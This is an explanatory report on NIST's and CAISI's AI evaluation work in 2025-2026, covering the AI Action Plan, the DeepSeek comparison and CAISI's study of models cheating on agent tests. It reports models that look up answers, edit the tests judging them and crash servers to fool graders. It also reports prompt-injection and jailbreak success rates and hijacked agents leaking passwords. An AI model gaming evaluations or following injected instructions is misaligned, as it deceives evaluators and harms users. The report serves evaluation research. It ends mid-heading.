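# NIST's part in building US capacity to evaluate AI, 2025 to 2026

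## NIST, AI evaluations and the institute that became CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Since 2023 it has housed a small center that tests AI systems. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST and the center to help build an "evaluations ecosystem": guidelines for federal agencies, regular meetings of evaluators, and better measurement science. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, governments run them to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, and buyers run them to find out whether the product works.

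NIST is a measurement agency, not a regulator. Its older work, which goes back more than 120 years, is calibrating instruments, selling reference materials of certified composition so that laboratories can check their own readings, and keeping official time. AI testing has the kind of problem such an agency exists to fix. Two competent teams can give the same model the same questions and report different scores because one team let the model use a calculator, gave it five tries, or worded the instructions better. Nobody can compare their scores until evaluators agree on how to run a test and what to report.

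Another, more practical reason is that NIST cannot fine developers, so they risk less by showing it an unreleased model. The drawback is that NIST cannot, on its own authority, demand a model, order a developer to publish a result or delay a release.

The guidance NIST writes is also voluntary. NIST publishes a draft, takes public comments, and revises the draft before issuing the final version. For example, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers numbered NIST AI 800-1, offered its practices as examples that organizations could apply "in a manner they deem appropriate". It came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the first version of NIST's testing center. Developers could use other methods, ideally with a written explanation of why they worked at least as well. Someone with authority can make voluntary guidance mandatory, as President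 Trump did in 2017 when he ordered federal agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which was voluntary when it came out in 2014.

### How evaluators test a model

The cheapest kind of evaluation is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that a program can apply. GPQA, a public benchmark that the institute cited in AI 800-1, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A script compares each answer with the key, and the score is the share of matches. Other benchmarks use practical tasks. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model gets a computer terminal and tries to break into a practice server where the organizers have hidden a string of text. A program can grade the exercise by checking whether the model returns the right string.

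Benchmarks are useful mainly because evaluators can quickly repeat them across many models. They are weaker as evidence about danger. A model's training data may have included the questions, and even if it did not, a score on a chemistry quiz does not show whether the model could help someone in a laboratory.

In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make the system do what its developer has forbidden. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long public red-teaming contest against AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. The agents ran on 22 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Contestants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, pieces of text written to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's, and more than 60,000 of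 them worked. That is about one in thirty, but the low rate is little reassurance because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

Gray Swan (2025), the security company that hosted that contest, announced in April 2025 that NIST's institute had joined its British counterpart as a judge. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another large contest that the center later worked on with the company. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes what appears to be the same event, in which 464 red teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each model.

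A red team's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the safeguards may have held or the testers may have had much less time than a real attacker would. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore advised developers to compare the team's skill, time and resources with those of the attacker they had in mind, and to make up any shortfall by giving the team extra access or an easier version of the task. It also wanted red teams to be independent of the developer, and suggested waiving terms of service and legal liability so that testers could work without fear of a lawsuit.

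Evaluators use uplift studies to measure what a model adds to a person's abilities, which neither of these methods does. In the laboratory version that the institute sketched, novices use an AI assistant to plan and troubleshoot a biological procedure, and physical measurements show whether the procedure worked. Calculating uplift also requires a comparison group that attempts the same task without the assistant. For example, if 40 of 100 people succeed with the assistant and 25 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The comparison group should have the resources people would have anyway, such as a search engine and textbooks; otherwise the measured uplift includes help that was already available.

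The institute argued that testing a person and a model together was worth the expense because many tasks don't split neatly into a part for the AI and a part for the human, so only testing the pair gives a directly meaningful result. Besides the cost, the difficulty is that evaluators can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen. They instead use a harmless organism with similar properties, or test single steps of the dangerous process, and then have to argue that the substitute is close enough.

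In AI 800-1, the institute put these methods in order. A developer would start with quick automated tests that are easier than the harmful task. A model that fails them almost certainly cannot do the task, so the developer can stop there. A model that passes might still be unable to do the task, so the evaluator must move on to slower, more realistic tests to find out. As models improve, the quick tests rule out fewer of them, and evaluators must rely on red teaming and uplift studies for the most capable ones.

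### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

NIST's testing center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST in response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute's job was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits, now called the NIST AI Consortium, to work with the institute on measurement.

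That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. It would work with the companies on how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. It also planned to collaborate with the British institute on suggestions to the companies for making their models safer. Access before release matters because the companies can still change a model in response to findings before the public uses it. But the memorandums were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the government's early access depended on the companies' continued goodwill.

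Alongside the testing, the institute was writing AI 800-1. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a much longer second one on January 15, 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The drafts covered deliberate misuse of "dual-use foundation models", a term from Biden's order for large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

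The institute set developers seven objectives: identify potential misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, put safeguards in place before deployment, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they did all this. Before training a model, the developer would first write "threat profiles", each stating who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks would lead to harm, and which of those tasks the model could help with. For biological and chemical threats, the suggested actors ranged from an organized violent group with some funding, through a single scientist with a doctorate, to a lone actor with little expertise. The developer would then judge the marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds beyond what such people can already do with existing tools.

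Under the fourth objective, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised evaluators to draw out the model's best possible performance by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, because an attacker would do the same. If evaluators can't match the effort an attacker could make, they should allow for the gap when they interpret the result. The institute also advised them to keep test questions out of the training data and measure any overlap.

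The institute acknowledged that little of this rested on settled science. It warned that testers may be unable to simulate a real attacker's resources, that a result on one task may not carry over to a closely related one, and that few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards would work in the real world. It also went beyond measurement, telling developers that it might be appropriate to delay developing a model if the available safeguards were not enough.

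On January 20, 2025, five days after the second public draft of AI 800-1 appeared, President Trump revoked the Biden order on which it partly rested. The comment period still ran until March 15 as planned. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's list of publications, *Guidelines* (2024), last updated in January 2025, includes AI 800-1 only as a second public draft, and as far as the public record shows, NIST neither finished the document nor formally withdrew it. NIST's 2026 guidance is narrower and mostly covers how to run a test and report the result. No completed NIST document has taken up AI 800-1's attempt to connect test results to decisions about whether to build or release a model.

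### A new name and a new mandate

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute's guidance, however, had not been binding.

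On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The term covers ordinary AI systems and does not imply superhuman abilities. CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and new documents use "SI" in their titles, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

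Lutnick's mandate outlasted the second renaming almost word for word. It now stands, with "SI" where he had "AI", on the center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Its tasks include:

- writing guidelines and best practices to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and helping industry develop voluntary standards;
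- making voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and how widely people adopt foreign ones;
- looking for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input can set off.

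CAISI must also coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, and represent American interests abroad against what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation. The institute had noted in AI 800-1 that a full assessment of chemical or biological risk needs sensitive information about threat actors and past incidents, which government bodies hold. Because CAISI's testing is unclassified, it cannot use any of that information that is classified.

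Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the move as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. In a July opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition.

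MacKenzie's reading fits the testing itself better, since the agreements with developers, the concern with weapons and cyberattacks, and the place inside NIST all carried over. Carvao's reading fits the policy around the tests. Lutnick asked for security guidelines and assessments of rivals, but he did not ask CAISI to advise developers on when a risk is too great to go ahead, which is where AI 800-1 had been heading. He also did not name the third danger in Biden's definition, a model that evades human control, though his "such as" leaves room for CAISI to test for it.

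## July 2025: what the AI Action Plan asked NIST to do

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the center, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which gave the center and the rest of NIST a much longer list of tasks. The plan, which Trump had ordered that January, contains roughly a hundred recommended actions for federal agencies, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and oversees implementation.

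Agencies have no legal duty to carry out the actions. In a 2026 estimate of what CAISI's work would cost, the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) described the plan as a "should" and not a "shall". NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists what each act of Congress "directs" NIST to do, but describes the contents of the plan as "recommended policy actions".

### The five actions on evaluation

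The section "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" has three introductory sentences and five actions. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. The actions describe a shared supply of guidance, methods, meetings and test sites, although the White House did not define "ecosystem".

The first action is for NIST, "including CAISI", to publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies run their own evaluations, both "for their distinct missions and operations and for compliance with existing law". For example, a benefits agency that wants a model to summarize disability claims needs to know how often the summaries leave out a diagnosis, which no general benchmark measures, and whether the system complies with privacy law. To deliver this action, NIST would have to finish at least one guideline that agency staff can apply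 to such a case. A draft would be only a start, and a guideline for AI developers would be only partly relevant. The White House also asked for "resources", so agencies could expect practical material such as software, sample test plans or datasets. But it did not tell agencies to run evaluations or follow NIST's advice, so NIST could complete the action without changing how agencies choose AI systems.

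The second action is to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and "other Federal science agencies" share the lead, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, explained the need for this work at an event covered in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025). He called model evaluation "an open scientific question" and said the state of the art was "literally having a biologist ask questions to the model". That understated what evaluators could do, since the AI Safety Institute had described automated tests, red teaming and uplift studies in AI 800-1 six months earlier. But he was right that they had no method they could scale and standardize across countries.

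Support for a science has no natural end point, so any test of whether NIST has delivered it must be modest. A fair minimum is for NIST to publish methods that other evaluators can apply and check, with evidence that the methods make results more valid or easier to repeat. Publishing a model's scores would not be enough, because they describe that model and may not help anyone measure the next one.

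The third action is the easiest to check, because it is the only one of the five with a number in it and CAISI alone is responsible for it. CAISI is to convene meetings "at least twice per year" where federal agencies and the research community share what they have learned about building evaluations. At that rate it should have held two meetings by July 2026, and a third would be due around the end of the year. To count, a meeting would have to include both agencies and researchers and be about building evaluations, not AI policy in general. A lack of money would be a weak excuse for not holding the meetings, because IFP judged that even a minimal version of CAISI could hold them. However, the White House did not ask CAISI to publish a record of the meetings, so it could hold useful ones that outsiders never hear about.

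The fourth action is to invest in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings. It is assigned to the Energy Department and NSF, not NIST. NSF has announced over $2 million in grants under this action, for fields such as farming and disaster response. The grants cover only planning, and NSF had already launched the program under Biden's 2023 order.

The fifth action is for the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium, which had existed since February 2024. Its members are to establish new measurement science together and identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics to promote the development of AI". To fulfill the action's purpose, the consortium would need not only to meet but to produce at least one technique or metric that its members have tried, that works beyond a small pilot, and that gives comparable results when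 different organizations use it. The White House set no date, named no technique to start with and did not say who would decide whether a technique was "proven".

### Deadline, money and legal force

None of the five actions has a deadline. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that White House officials expected agencies to implement the plan over the next six to twelve months, which would mean between January and July 2026. That is a reasonable amount of time to publish a guideline or hold two meetings, but much too short to settle how to measure AI.

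The plan also came without new money. *Trump AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, noted that the White House had not asked Congress to fund the research investments, including testbeds. Agencies would apparently have to pay for them from existing budgets, which the administration had already cut along with staff. IFP later estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the plan assigned it, and that it had about $15 million.

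The plan's lack of legal force matters less for NIST than for CAISI. A 2020 law directed NIST to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and a 2022 law directed it to set up its own AI testbeds, so NIST has a legal basis for much of this work whatever happens to the plan. No statute establishes CAISI, which Lutnick had just reshaped by announcement. Kratsios said at the same event that Congress could now give the center "statutory cover" for its long-term work. In 2024, the House Science Committee had passed a bill to authorize a similar center.

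### National-security testing is in another part of the plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* lists its section on an "evaluations ecosystem" under innovation, alongside sections on manufacturing and scientific datasets. The section's introduction calls evaluations "a critical tool" for establishing how reliable AI is, and how well it performs, in regulated industries. It adds that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. The focus is on whether a product works, which is what a bank supervisor or a medical-device reviewer would want to know. The White House put testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities elsewhere.

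The AI Action Plan puts the testing of frontier models for severe risks under international diplomacy and security. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. The first of four actions is for CAISI to work with developers on testing their frontier models for national-security risks, with help from agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks. The others are to assess adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other threats, recruit leading AI researchers into government, and build national-security evaluations and keep them up to date.

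The plan names CAISI in all four of these actions but in only two of the five on the evaluations ecosystem, those covering the guidelines and the meetings. As written, the plan makes national-security testing CAISI's main job and leaves much of the ecosystem work to the rest of NIST and other agencies.

The two parts of the plan serve different users. An agency that follows NIST's guidelines tests whether a product it plans to use does its job, while CAISI tests what an attacker could do with a developer's strongest model. NIST is supposed to publish its guidelines, but none of the four national-security actions calls for anyone to publish methods or results. Lutnick required CAISI's evaluations to be unclassified, but unclassified results can still be kept confidential.

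Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. NIST could give the benefits agency an excellent test for claim summaries and leave the country no better at finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. CAISI could discover such a capability and warn the developer in private, which would give the benefits agency nothing it can use. The agency guidelines don't need a weapons test to succeed, but completing them would not prove that the government can test frontier models. NIST should be judged first on whether it delivered the actions the White House gave it, and then, separately, on whether the results meet the needs of frontier-risk testing.

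The two questions overlap in measurement science. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, inflates scores on tests of both tax law and hacking. Poor elicitation, where the evaluator fails to draw out the model's best performance, makes either score too low. Both kinds of testing benefit if NIST makes progress on problems like these.

Neither part of the plan covers testing whether a model would evade human control, the third danger in Biden's definition. The closest section is on interpretability and control, under which CAISI is to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a technology program and join other agencies in organizing a hackathon to test AI systems. The White House's stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected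 that the plan's focus on beating China played down the danger of powerful AI systems operating outside anyone's control.

### How policy groups received it

Policy groups mostly liked the White House plan's evaluation provisions, and several liked the national-security part best. Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists national-security evaluations first and the evaluations ecosystem fourth. Bullock called the science of evaluating AI capabilities still "in its infancy" and saw a few promising ways for CAISI and other agencies to help. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments by staff of the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers recalled that it had been unclear whether CAISI would survive the change of administration. He hoped that its central role in the plan would help it attract talent and work with industry.

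Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the plan as a whole "unbalanced" but counted its support for evaluations among the positives. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the continued role of NIST and CAISI in setting standards.

None of the five actions gives an agency the power to approve an AI model or keep one off the market, and some of the praise overstated them. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the ecosystem to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, which a company needs before it can sell a new drug in the United States.

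The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, called the five actions "good stuff" but warned that evaluations are "highly dual use", because developers can also use the weaknesses they expose to make models more capable. That second use may be why the idea appealed to a White House intent on winning the AI race, and it fits the consortium's instruction to find metrics that "promote the development of AI". For most parts of the plan, his main objection was that the provisions lacked force, the approach did not look especially effective, or the White House had left something out.

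Some also questioned whether agencies would follow through. Jenny Marron of IAPS observed that the three executive orders released so far dealt only with the parts of the plan that promote American AI, and asked whether the security parts would get orders too. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists calculated that nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations involved the Commerce Department and doubted that it could hire the experts to carry them out. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much.

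### How NIST matched its work to the plan

On March 27, 2026, eight months into the White House's six-to-twelve-month window, NIST reported its progress to its outside advisory committee. In its slides, NIST (2026) counted more than 25 actions that name it directly, out of more than 90 in the plan. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025) gives CAISI's own count of seventeen "taskings". These totals depend on how one counts joint actions. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) puts the whole plan at 103 recommendations, and a table by Curl puts it at about 125 to 150.

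The slides are more useful for showing how NIST matched its projects to the plan's actions, though some of the matches are loose. Under the action on guidelines for federal agencies, NIST listed AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark tests, but the slide gives the goal as guidelines "for frontier developers". NIST also listed a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems and defending organizations against attackers who use AI. An agency would learn little from it about running an evaluation.

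NIST listed a series of public webinars in response to the request for twice-yearly meetings. The March webinar, on international AI standards, drew over 1,700 registrations, and the April one, on measuring AI agents, drew more than 1,000. But NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the series, not CAISI, and its stated purpose is to inform the public about the laboratory's work and collect feedback. This differs from the exchange between agencies and researchers that the White House described.

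CAISI leads a regular gathering of agencies, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it founded when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. Its members are all government bodies, so it does not bring in the research community. NIST appropriately counted the taskforce toward the national-security evaluations.

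NIST listed a wide range of projects under measurement science, from new research on AI agents that cheat on tests to a blog post on agent hijacking published in January 2025, six months before the plan. It also listed CAISI's evaluations of frontier models under both measurement science and national security. Listing them under both is defensible if the evaluations produce methods that others can use, but the scores alone would not count as measurement science by the stricter test.

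The consortium had made the least progress. In March 2026, a "re-envisioned" version was still listed on the slide for future work, and NIST later announced that it would have six task groups on measurement science and evaluation. The plan still serves as CAISI's list of tasks. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, 2026, the day after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, the seventeen taskings "remain relevant and as important as ever".

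## August 2025 to January 2026: first published evaluations and models that cheat on tests

CAISI tested models and published some of the results before it issued new guidance on testing. In the six months after the AI Action Plan, it released a comparison of Chinese and American models, a study of how models had cheated on its own tests, and a list of questions that it thought measurement science had yet to answer. These are the best public evidence of how CAISI worked during that period.

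### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had shaken the technology industry that January. The White House had asked for evaluations of Chinese frontier models in its plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

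DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI did this instead of using DeepSeek's online service. That gave CAISI control over the test conditions, but the results may not match what users of the online service get, because DeepSeek can add filters there.

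Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. In Cybench, the model attempts 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions. In CVE-Bench, it must break into a server by exploiting a particular known vulnerability, and in SWE-bench Verified it fixes real bugs from the history of open-source software. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) also lists GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and three mathematics contests, including OTIS-AIME. CAISI repeated many of the scores in a later evaluation. These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved on six of the benchmarks:

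| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

NIST's main finding was that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. The scores support this, but the lead varies a lot. GPT-5 was 33.5 percentage points ahead on Cybench, while the best American model led by about one point on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and OTIS-AIME, and beat gpt-oss on four of these six benchmarks. The comparison with gpt-oss would have mattered most to a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers, because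 gpt-oss was the only American model in the group with downloadable weights.

The security tests produced wider gaps. Agent hijacking is prompt injection through an email, file or web page that the agent reads while doing its job. CAISI tested for hijacking with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that NIST had already used on an Anthropic model. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, of which Ticong gives one pair. R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

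CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests worded this way, while the American models complied with 8%. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker against this technique, but it doesn't establish that the American models were well protected.

### How CAISI measured cost

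CAISI found that GPT-5-mini, an American model, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks, despite the reputation of DeepSeek's models for being cheap. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long, but CAISI compared the cost of completing whole tasks. A model with a higher price per token can cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens. For example, a task that takes 30,000 tokens at $1 per million costs three cents, while a model priced at $2 per million that needs only 10,000 tokens can do it for two cents.

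In a 2026 evaluation, CAISI described its method in more detail. It took the tasks that both models had solved and averaged each model's cost on them, at the developers' listed prices. This avoids rewarding a model for failing cheaply, but it also leaves out the tasks that only one model could solve, which are often the hard ones. The method does not seem to favor American models, because in that evaluation a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

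Press coverage often overlooked the choice of reference model, which matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Tom's Hardware reported that American models in general cost around 35% less than DeepSeek. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* reported instead that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but if a model costs 35% less than DeepSeek, DeepSeek costs roughly 54% more than that model.

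### What critics said of the comparison

Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the same week, which might make some of the results moot. The objection is fair, but it applies to nearly any careful evaluation of models from a company that releases new ones every few months.

Eric Hartford went much further in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accusing the government of using fear to sabotage open-source AI. He stressed that NIST had shown no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft, and he is right that the published results don't show any. A model that is easy to hijack helps outside attackers, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek planted anything. He was wrong to say that the criticism had "nothing to do with security", because a twelvefold difference in hijacking matters to anyone building an agent that reads email.

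The weakest part of the release was its political framing, with Commerce Secretary Lutnick declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own report was far more careful. As MeriTalk noted, CAISI called the results preliminary, wrote that including models in the evaluation did not "assert their superiority over any other model", and warned of known methodological limitations.

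In November 2025, CAISI ran many of the same benchmarks on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and in December it published the results beside the earlier scores. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, and the two models tied at 40% on Cybench. Reusing benchmarks allows such comparisons but also repeats any flaws in them, and by the time it published the Kimi results, CAISI had found flaws in three of the benchmarks.

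### What CAISI counted as cheating

In the hacking and software tests, the model works as an agent with tools that it can also use to get around the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, describes what they found when they searched the center's old test records for such cases.

CAISI's researchers defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, so that the model solves the task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". A model can cheat by this definition without breaking any stated rule. According to *1. Background*, the first part of CAISI's full write-up, the evaluator's intent is what counts, and the researchers did not try to work out whether a model should have known better. This is a sensible choice for a measurement agency, because a score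 is equally misleading whether the model cheated knowingly or just found the easiest route.

Hamin and Edelman divided cheating into two kinds. In one, solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough online. This is different from the better-known problem of test questions appearing in a model's training data. Writing the benchmark after the model's release prevents that problem, but an agent with internet access can still look up the answers.

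In grader gaming, a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. Scorers check for something a program can observe, such as whether a server has gone down, and the model may find an unintended way to produce that result.

Other groups had already found both problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in January 2025 that models were tampering with tests and scoring code, often successfully. Scale AI, a company that also runs evaluations, found models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. When it blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve without cheating, so any model that passed must have cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

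### How CAISI searched its records

CAISI had too many transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, for people to read them all. CAISI's *3. Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it used language models to review them. CAISI gave each model the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. The models could also use an "other" category for new kinds of cheating.

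Three different models reviewed each transcript and rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI kept findings with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

The researchers started with reviewers that flagged too much, reasoning that removing false alarms is easier than finding missed cases. For example, they asked early versions to flag every internet search. Cases where the reviewers disagreed showed the researchers which rules were unclear. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped a great deal, because without it they tended to mistake an unusual but honest solution for a cheat.

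Since people checked the reported cases, false accusations should be rare. Nobody checked all the transcripts that the reviewers had passed, so the rates are minimums:

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of attempts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the software, with the bug fixed | 0.1% |
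| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Crashed the server without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

Most of these numbers are small, but they are averages over several models, and CAISI found that the cheating was concentrated in a few of them. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five cases where a model passed the tests without a proper fix. It attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was 1%, five times the average. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four cases and o3, an older OpenAI model, for the other.

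Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one set of Cybench records tried at least once to guess the hidden string, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was ever right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests that would judge their work. The edits didn't affect their scores because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. Without that step, the edits would have produced false successes.

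### What a few cheats do to a ranking

CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks in the records CAISI searched, so each task was worth almost seven percentage points. Suppose model A solves nine tasks honestly. Model B solves eight honestly and gets credit for two more by crashing the server. What happens next depends on whether the evaluator notices, and on what the evaluator does about it:

| Treatment of B's two cheats | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
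|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 9 of 15 (60%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | B |
| Count them as failures | 9 of 15 (60%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | A |
| Throw out the two attempts | 9 of 15 (60%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | B |

CAISI suggested discarding attempts that involve cheating where cheating is rare, and automatically counting them as failures where it is common. As the example shows, the two methods can give opposite rankings. The evaluator can find out whether B could have done the two tasks honestly only by closing the loophole and running them again.

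Cheating could have changed which model scored higher on CVE-Bench, where CAISI reported 66.7% for Opus 4 and 65.6% for GPT-5. CAISI named Opus 4, but not GPT-5, among the models it caught getting credit on this benchmark without exploiting the vulnerability. If 4.8% of Opus 4's attempts were cheats and none of GPT-5's were, counting the cheats as failures would lower Opus 4's score to 61.9%, below GPT-5's. This is only an illustration, because 4.8% is an average across models and CAISI may have looked for cheating in different runs from the ones that produced these scores.

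The comparison with DeepSeek is much more reliable, because the American lead was too big for cheating to explain. Every model that CAISI named as cheating successfully was American, so any uncorrected cheating probably favored the American models. But even if CAISI had run GPT-5 only once on each of the 40 Cybench tasks, the model's three cheats would account for only 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over DeepSeek V3.1.

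### What CAISI advised

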